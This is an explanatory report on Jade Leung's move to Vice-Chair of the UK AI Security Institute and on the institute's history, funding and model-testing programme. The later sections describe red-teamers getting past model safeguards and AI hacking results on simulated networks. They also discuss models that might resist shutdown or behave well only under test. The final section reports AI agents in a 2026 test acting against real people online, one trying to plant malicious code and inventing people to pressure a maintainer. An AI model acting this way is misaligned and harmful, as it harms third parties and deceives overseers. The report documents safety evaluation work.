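# Jade Leung's appointment as Vice-Chair of the UK AI Security Institute

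## What was announced in September 2026, and what the institute is

On 23 September 2026 the UK government announced two new posts for Dr Jade Leung, as Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and as the AI Taskforce's Security Advisor. AISI is the government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks, such as helping people hack or make biological weapons. The AI Taskforce is a much newer unit that Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up in July 2026 to direct the government's AI strategy.

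Leung already worked for the institute. According to TIME's profile *Jade Leung*, she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's Chief Technology Officer (CTO), leading its technical work. From August 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. Her departure from both roles was announced along with her new posts.

### The notice of 23 September

This account comes from a short news story on the government's website, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The headline and first sentence are about the appointment. In the next paragraph, the Cabinet Office said Leung would "step back from her full-time roles" as adviser and CTO at the end of September "due to personal circumstances". It gave no other reason.

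The appointment is better read as a move out of executive work than as the promotion the headline might suggest. The Cabinet Office's only description of what Leung would do in either of the new posts was that she would "continue to provide strategic advice on AI safety and security".

The plural in "full-time roles" is a little odd. Leung stayed on as CTO when the UK government made her the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025 (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*), so presumably the two jobs together were full-time.

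Leung's third new post was to be outside government, as a Distinguished Visiting Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University in California. The Cabinet Office described the fellowship as part-time but gave no indication of hours for her other two new positions. The government promised a new Adviser on AI "in due course", with no name or date, but made no such promise about the CTO's post.

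Two ministers also praised Leung. Burnham credited her with leaving Britain better prepared for the opportunities and challenges of AI, but mentioned no particular piece of work. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building up the institute, securing an AI deal between the UK and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Farewell compliments are poor evidence of how much of this was Leung's own doing. Still, two of Narayan's three items have little to do with testing models, which suggests that her job as adviser had expanded beyond the institute's work.

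The notice does not list the duties of either government post or give a start date, pay or length of term. It also does not explain how the government chose her or indicate whether it considered anyone else. By 22 November the AI Security Institute's website listed her as Vice-Chair, directly below its Chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and mentioned her role at the Taskforce. She had therefore taken up the posts by then, but the entry covers her career and does not describe what a Vice-Chair does.

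### Where the institute came from

The institute grew out of a temporary team. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Hogarth became the taskforce's chair that June. Ministers wanted it to have the speed and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the field's term for the most capable models of the day. It is a different body from Burnham's AI Taskforce of 2026.

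Sunak has traced the idea to a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled in a New York Times report, which The Indian Express carried in May 2026, that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November 2023 he hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced the AI Safety Institute as a permanent successor to the team.

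The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The case for having a state body do this was roughly that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that governments keep secret. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know how to build it. Finally, ministers needed to understand the technology to write good rules for it.

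This gave the institute three functions. It would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. It would carry out basic research on safety, partly because the government doubted that evaluations alone could be enough. It would also pass information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis.

According to the same document, the institute is not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions about whether to release one.

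The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, as recorded in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's home at the time. The renamed institute had a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office.

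Ten days later Kyle told MPs, in a statement repeated in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. But the 2023 document had named societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four areas for the first evaluations, so "always" is a stretch, at least on paper. The renaming narrowed the written remit, even if the staff continued their existing work, as Kyle insisted they would.

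The institute remained concerned about losing control of AI after the change. In his statement, Kyle warned that danger might come from the models as well as from people misusing them. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on how reliably AI systems behave as intended and on how to keep control of those that don't. It also listed work on how AI could influence people's views, so some of its societal research also remains.

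### What it can ask for, and what it cannot demand

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This was still the position in August 2026, when Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that the institute neither approves nor bans models.

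The institute's work therefore depends on developers' consent, especially to pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. Companies have granted quite a lot of this access. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. Developers get the institute's findings in return. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the faults his team finds and then report back.

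The extent of this openness is less clear. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The Indian Express reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safeguards but not their training methods, though neither account confirms this.

The arrangement was still voluntary at the end of November 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a power to require either.

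### Staff and money

Published figures for the institute's size probably count different things. The AI Security Institute gives "100+ technical staff" and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without a number. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in all. If the institute's count is right, the total must be higher than the newspaper's figure, which is closer to the size of the technical staff alone. In late November 2026, the institute's website still placed it inside DSIT, a department the government had closed in July, so other details on the site may also be out of date.

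Pay limits who joins the institute. Staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many have turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Most of the multi-year commitment behind that figure seems to date from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute, which it described as a directorate of DSIT. In September 2026, Mint's *AI oversight* compared the institute's funding with that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gets about $10 million a year. At that autumn's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. It is also less than one per cent of the operating expenses of Anthropic, one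 of the companies the institute tests, which were more than $12 billion in the previous year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

In the autumn 2026 Budget, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released on 24 October. The Treasury did not say over how many years it would spend the money. Over two years, the sum would nearly double the institute's present budget, while over four it would add a bit less than half.

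The £120 million is often easy to confuse with larger totals. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a breakdown by the technology industry's trade association, put the Budget's AI security money at more than £415 million. The institute's share is the second largest of four:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats | £165 million |
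| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million |

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also highlighted £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, go rogue. This is close to the institute's own work.

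By the end of November, 10 Downing Street was saying that the Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money was to pay for tests of frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for better protection of councils, schools and hospitals. The release gives no breakdown of either figure, and the £200 million does not match the £240 million reported for the institute alone in 2025. The £500 million is probably a total for AI and cyber security together, with about a quarter going to the institute.

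Five months before the Budget, the New York Times reported that the institute was "backed by 360 million pounds of government money". That figure must come from something other than the £240 million plus the new £120 million, although they add up to the same amount.

### July to December 2026

- July: Burnham's government closes DSIT, creates the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which takes over responsibility for the institute, and sets up the AI Taskforce.
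- 21 August: UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete is the institute's new director and Nate Burnikell its chief strategy officer. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, returns to the intelligence agency GCHQ.
- 23 September: The Cabinet Office announces Leung's new posts.
- End of September: Leung leaves her posts as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and as CTO.
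- 22 October: Governments and companies around the world take websites offline after AI models find critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* recounts.
- 24 October: The Treasury sets out its AI package, with the extra £120 million for the institute.
- 28 October: The Chancellor, John Healey, presents the Budget.
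- 29 November: De Zoete and Burnikell write to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. The institute publishes their letter the next day, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.
- 30 November: Burnham warns a committee of senior MPs that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. He announces a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair.
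- 9 December: The government is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan.

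## Leung's research and policy work before she joined the government

Leung earned a first-class degree in civil engineering in 2015 and won a Rhodes scholarship for postgraduate study at Oxford in 2016, according to the MDWiki entry *Jade Leung (engineer)*. The degree seems to be from the University of Auckland in New Zealand, because the entry cites that university's register of graduates. At Oxford she moved to international relations and submitted her doctoral thesis in July 2019.

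While a student, Leung worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where she helped to found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to GovAI's biography. She was its first Head of Research and Partnerships. An Oxford profile, *Showing articles associated with Jade Leung*, lists her main interest as the role of private companies in governing AI. Few people worked on such questions then, and she told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that she enjoyed being there for the field's earliest days.

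Leung had experience in social enterprise and government advice, according to the page for her November 2019 TEDx talk, *Why governing artificial intelligence is our opportunity to shape the long term future?* GovAI lists her as a contributor to the AI chapter of *Futureproof*, a piece of policy advice about the UK.

In January 2021 the entrepreneur Matt Clifford interviewed her about her thesis for more than two hours on his podcast. (He later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and she succeeded him in 2025.) The episode's description refers to her GovAI job in the past tense, so she had probably left by then. Her next known post was at OpenAI, where she became governance lead (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Her exact start date is unclear, but she was there by May 2023 and left that October.

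### The thesis: who ends up controlling a new technology

In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) asked how states, companies and researchers would contend for control of AI. She thought history could help answer the question, though many people at the time believed AI was so new that the past offered little guidance. She found older technologies that resembled AI, looked for a pattern in the politics around them, and projected it forward.

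She called these "strategic general purpose technologies", meaning that they have uses across the whole economy, can make their developers a lot of money, and matter to national security. Leung considered seven and kept aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography (the science of secret codes), studying how each developed in the United States. She dropped nuclear technology because its uses are too narrow, and microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low. That rating looks strange now. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, largely because of AI.

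In Leung's model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Companies want profit, and researchers want to do research. These aims stay the same, but the power to pursue them shifts among the three groups. At first the government pays for most of the research, because any commercial return is too uncertain for private investors. Once there are products to sell, private money takes over, companies build up the staff and equipment needed to stay ahead, and the government becomes a customer. Then there is often a shock, such as an accident, an attack or a foreign rival catching up, and the government uses its unique power to make law.

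Cryptography is probably the easiest case to follow. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, did much of the early work in secret. When academics began to publish their own research in the 1970s, the NSA pressed some of them to withdraw papers and asked to review others before publication. When companies later started selling encryption, they fought the NSA over export controls and the weaker technical standards it was promoting. The companies largely won in public, getting looser export controls in the 1990s and afterwards holding off most demands for compulsory access to decrypted data. Meanwhile, less visible companies were cooperating with the government.

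Leung expected seven trends as a technology matured, and compared them with what happened in each case:

| Expected trend | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends more on companies' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop companies spreading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The public turns on companies that sell to the state | No | No | Yes |
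| State support matters less to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state restricts researchers' knowledge and movement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company support matters more to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash with companies over ethics | No | Yes | No |

The model did well on money and state control, and badly on public and ethical pressure. Leung offered reasonable explanations for the misses afterwards, for example that aerospace companies depend on government contracts and that few people object when they take them. But she had also revised the model partly in response to the same three cases, so even the good results are weaker evidence than they look, and AI was the model's first real test.

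One of Leung's three predictions for AI was that the US government would rein in AI companies, particularly through export controls, although many commentators thought the companies were already too big to regulate. She expected such controls to work poorly on software because they had done little to stop the spread of cryptography. The US did use export controls, as she predicted, but its restrictions on chips apply mainly to hardware.

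She also predicted that AI companies would split over working with the military. In 2018 Google had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. Leung thought this was more likely to be an exception, though many people took it as a sign of how the industry would behave. She noted that the defence start-up Anduril had since begun working on Maven.

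Finally, she predicted that AI researchers would lose influence. Her evidence was that, despite protests from their own staff, Amazon had continued to sell facial recognition to government customers and Microsoft had kept its contracts with the US immigration authorities.

She cautioned that AI could still break the pattern if companies became richer and more powerful than any before them, or if researchers organised well enough to keep their influence. The thesis also contains little advice about what anyone should do. In her conclusion, Leung asked whether people could step in at the right moment to avoid the most damaging conflicts, but left the question for later work. The papers she co-wrote in 2023 come much closer to an answer.

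### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for regulating the most capable AI models by law. OpenAI posted the paper on its website on 6 July 2023 (*Frontier AI regulation*, 2023).

The paper has 24 authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Leung was one of three credited with a significant part in its writing, research, convening and direction. According to a note on the first page, no author necessarily endorses every claim, so the paper is not necessarily a statement of her own views. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but some authors would have preferred a definition based on whether a developer was pushing beyond existing capabilities.

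Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why the usual approach, which is to regulate AI where people use it (in hospitals or policing, say), would not be enough:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, and may not find out by testing it. Users discovered after release that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step.
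- **Unsafe deployment.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. The same ability can also be harmless or harmful depending on who is using it.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model is expensive, but copying one is cheap. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week.

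The problems make each other worse. If a company releases a model without knowing it is dangerous, and someone copies it, no regulator can get it back. The authors therefore wanted rules to start during development, before a model has any users.

They proposed that governments work with AI developers, academics and consumer groups on safety standards, which could later become law. They also suggested registration, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers, because regulators would need to know what companies were doing.

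Anderljung and colleagues also considered how to make companies comply. They thought voluntary certification was a useful start but probably insufficient. A stronger option was a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, keep them out of the market. The strongest was requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. They compared this with the rules for new drugs and experimental aircraft, but said licensing was only justified for the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023.

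Under the standards, developers would assess each model's risks, let outside experts test it, and use the results to decide whether to release it. A chatbot that could answer school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. If a model could design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should keep it secure and unreleased, and should consider deleting it. After releasing a model, the developer would do a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months.

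### Capture, small companies and other objections

Anderljung and colleagues raised several objections to their own proposals, including the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the body meant to oversee it. Regulators need experts, and many of the best AI experts work for the companies. The same concern applies to the paper, given who wrote it. They recommended that governments hire more experts, consult academics and civil society, rotate officials between jobs, and make regulators wait before working for companies they have overseen.

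I would not expect these measures to be enough.

 A waiting period, for instance, does nothing about people who move from a company into government, as Leung did three months later.

Smaller developers were another concern, because the cost of compliance falls hardest on them. The authors suggested subsidies, and an exemption for any model trained with less than a set amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations, which was perhaps more than any model had used by then. Only rich companies could afford to exceed that threshold, so the exemption is a better reply. It may not last, though, because developers can get the same capabilities from less computing power as training methods improve. The authors proposed lowering the threshold over time, but each reduction could bring smaller companies back within the rules.

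Licensing could also give lasting power to the few companies that held a licence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to support wide access to low-risk systems and to have powers against abuse of market dominance. They were less sure what to do about a government that abused its control over AI, and mostly listed questions for others to work on. In response to the complaint that regulation slows innovation, they accepted that it has costs, but tentatively thought that narrow rules for a few models could help smaller companies by letting them build on those models with more confidence.

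### Testing for extreme risks

All of this depends on being able to tell which models are dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) addressed that problem in May 2023, two months before the regulation paper. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind was the first of 21 authors and Leung was the sixth. The paper does not list each author's contribution, but it thanks Leung for co-organising a one-day workshop on dangerous capability tests in February 2023.

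The authors used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause such harm, for example by hacking, manipulating people or helping to build weapons. Alignment evaluations test whether it would, for example by pursuing goals that nobody gave it or resisting being shut down.

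The distinction matters because people can misuse a model that has no harmful tendencies of its own. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm when misused or when the model has the wrong goals. The developer would then need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

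That evidence is harder to get. A capability test can be quite concrete. In Google DeepMind's "Make-me-say" test, for example, a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. But a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is very weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect decisions at each stage:

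1. **Before training,** the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. **During training,** it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it pauses, changes the training method or settles for a weaker model.
3. **Before release,** its own staff and outsiders test the model, with enough time to do so properly. The developer may then add safeguards, limit access or cancel the release.
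4. **After release,** it widens access gradually, watches for surprises and tests again after major updates.

They thought that some models would need testing even before a company's own staff used them, since a coding assistant could insert hidden flaws into the company's software. In a mature system, an outside auditor or regulator might also have to approve a risky training run.

The most serious objection is that tests can miss things. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been available for many months before researchers showed how much better it did when it reasoned step by step. Other abilities may appear only in larger models, which makes forecasts from small ones unreliable. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well only during the test. And if developers train models to pass the tests, good scores may be misleading, as Volkswagen's rigged emissions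 results were.

Shevlane and colleagues recommended drawing out hidden abilities, keeping some tests secret, and studying a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They did not claim that this would catch everything, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, which concedes most of the objection. Finding a dangerous ability is a good reason to hold a model back, but finding none is a much weaker reason to release it. They also listed too much trust in test results among the main limitations.

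### What had become law or practice by late 2026

The testing proposals were adopted faster than the legal ones. In 2023 only a few organisations were running such tests. By 2026 the institute was also running them, often before models were released. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was much like those Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to make, though it was the company's own choice.

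In July 2024, *From Principles to Rules* still described risk assessments and security measures as things frontier developers "could be required" to do. It cited British guidance, the EU's AI Act and an American executive order as sources of possible requirements, though these three have since diverged.

Britain has kept its arrangements voluntary, while the EU has come closest to what the regulation paper proposed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

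The American order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that September, with rules on publishing safety plans, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

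None of these measures requires a licence to train or release a frontier model.

### Why she left OpenAI

Leung took a large pay cut to join the institute. In 2024 she told TIME it was worth it for the chance to shape how AI is governed. She believed that decisions about AI should be made by "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" rather than by the companies that develop it.

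This explanation fits her earlier writing. The regulation paper called for outside scrutiny and more technical experts in government, and her thesis described how states fall behind companies in the ability to develop new technology. But she gave the explanation almost a year after the move, when part of her job was to recruit people to the institute, so it may slightly simplify her thinking at the time. The institute also had less power than her answer might suggest, because companies still made the decisions about release.

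## The testing programme she led as Chief Technology Officer

Leung joined the institute in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, but she seems to have become CTO some months later. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, which Hogarth wrote in May 2024, listed her appointment among what the institute had done since February. TIME's profile describes her as leaving OpenAI to become CTO, which probably combines the two steps.

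The progress report does not describe the CTO's duties. Hogarth placed Leung in a "research leadership team" with three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. That November, Oliver Ilott and Leung looked back on the institute's work in *Our First Year*, which he signed as director and she signed as CTO. She was probably the senior executive for all the technical work, while the research directors led the science in their own fields.

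Leung had to build a team, as the department had only one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and over 100 technical staff by the time she left. Its results are the work of all these people, so they are better evidence about the programme than about her. In her last year as CTO she was also advising the Prime Minister, so others presumably ran more of the testing from day to day.

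### How the institute tests a model

The institute first chooses which model to evaluate by considering how much harm the model's abilities could do to national security or society, and how easily people can get hold of it, according to a summary by techUK (2024).

The institute then needs access to the model. At Bletchley, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta promised to collaborate on safety testing, and voluntary agreements that allow testing before release followed. The kind of access needed depends on the test. For some tests, the developer lets the institute switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that testers can see the most the model can do. For others, the filters have to stay on because they are what is being tested.

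Next, staff decide which risks to test for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers six areas: hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, loss of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

The tests of capability run from cheap to expensive:

- Question sets and short puzzles, which software marks automatically.
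- Long written tasks, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment. Other AI models score the plan from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that it lacks something essential.
- Agent tasks, in which a model gets a goal and some tools and works alone through many steps. The institute's "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks, belong here.
- Studies with people, which compare how well participants do something with a model's help and without it.

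The studies with people come closest to measuring what a minister would want to know, which is whether a model lets someone do something dangerous that they could not do before. A question set is much quicker to run, but a model can answer biology questions well and still be little use to a person in a laboratory.

Testers usually repeat each task ten times, because a model's answers vary. They also have to give the model a good "scaffold", the software that lets it use tools and divide up its work. A better scaffold raised one leading model's score on the institute's hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, so a model that fails a test may have failed because of its set-up.

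The institute's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers. They try to make a model answer requests that its developer's policy forbids, and record how long they take to succeed reliably.

AISI gives its findings to the developer and to officials. In its first two years it did not share most of them more widely, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, however, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has published far more about named models in 2026. It still sensibly keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the results.

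### Inspect

The institute wrote its own software for running these tests, called Inspect, and released it free in April 2024 for anyone to use or change. It handles the parts that most evaluations share. Testers can use it to write a model's instructions, give the model tools, hold a conversation over several turns, and have a second model mark the answers.

Without a shared tool like Inspect, each university or company has to build its own testing software before it can run its first test, and small differences in that software make results hard to compare. Hogarth presented Inspect partly as a way for academics, start-ups, large companies and governments to coordinate.

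Inspect had few ready-made tests at first, so in November 2024 the institute released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of them. AISI's publications page lists later additions. A sandboxing toolkit, from August 2025, helps testers run AI agents in sealed-off environments. Inspect Scout, from early 2026, helps them search agents' long transcripts, which can show whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because something broke.

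Inspect probably depends less on the institute's special access to models than any other part of the programme. A researcher with no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic can use it to test any model on the market, but it doesn't provide early access to models or versions with their filters removed.

### What the tests found

The institute's first published results, from May 2024, provide a useful baseline. They covered five models that were already public. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the models could manage basic to intermediate hacking challenges and had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but could not complete long tasks that needed planning. They made reasonable plans but failed to correct early mistakes, and sometimes reported finishing steps they had not done.

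The December 2025 Trends Report drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute had written over 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than theirs, which works out to a score of roughly 61%.

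The institute also tested whether this knowledge helped beginners. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean success for just over half of the AI group. This test covered only written protocols, but AISI also reported that beginners with a model's help could succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory.

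The testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But getting past the safeguards was becoming harder. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

That comparison is about biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend best, and progress elsewhere was slower. Safeguards also did not improve automatically as models became more capable. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. How much effort companies put into their defences seemed to matter much more, which is fairly encouraging because they can choose to change it.

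Safeguards are much less effective on open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and easily remove the protections. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. So even if a closed model has good safeguards, people may be able to get similar abilities without them only about half a year later.

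### Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's best-known evaluation while Leung was CTO was its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

The first was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

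These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves many steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take full control of it, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

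Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

Both ranges were easy targets in some important ways. They had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once inside their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

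### How fast the models are improving at hacking

The May publication also updated the institute's estimate of how quickly these abilities were growing. The estimate is based on the length of task that a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the institute estimated the times for the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks and calculated the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

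In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Doubling every eight months means 1.5 doublings a year, which multiplies the length by about 2.8 (2^1.5). Doubling every 4.7 months means about 2.55 doublings a year, which multiplies it by about 5.9 (2^2.55).

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the difference would look like this:

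| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Task length after one year | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1 hour 34 minutes | about 9 hours |

After one year, the faster rate gives tasks about twice as long as the slower rate does, and after two years, more than four times as long. These figures are only arithmetic, and the institute warned against treating its curve as a forecast.

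The trend in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, while the newer estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Some of the change probably comes from leaving out the slower early years, so it doesn't show that progress suddenly sped up between November and February.

The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust to the choice of models. Dropping any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. Data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, implied 4.2 months for software tasks over a similar period. The weaker point is that only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more.

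This soon mattered, because Mythos Preview completed all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well, and both models beat the 4.7-month trend, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text they could process per task. The institute keeps this limit so that it can compare models over time. Without it, success rates were too high to calculate a task length, so the institute needed harder tests.

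### The incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, while Leung was still CTO, one of the institute's harder tests went wrong. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of the runs.

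The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

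The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none had broken out of its sealed environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed. It is also unclear how far the agents believed that the exercise was fictional.

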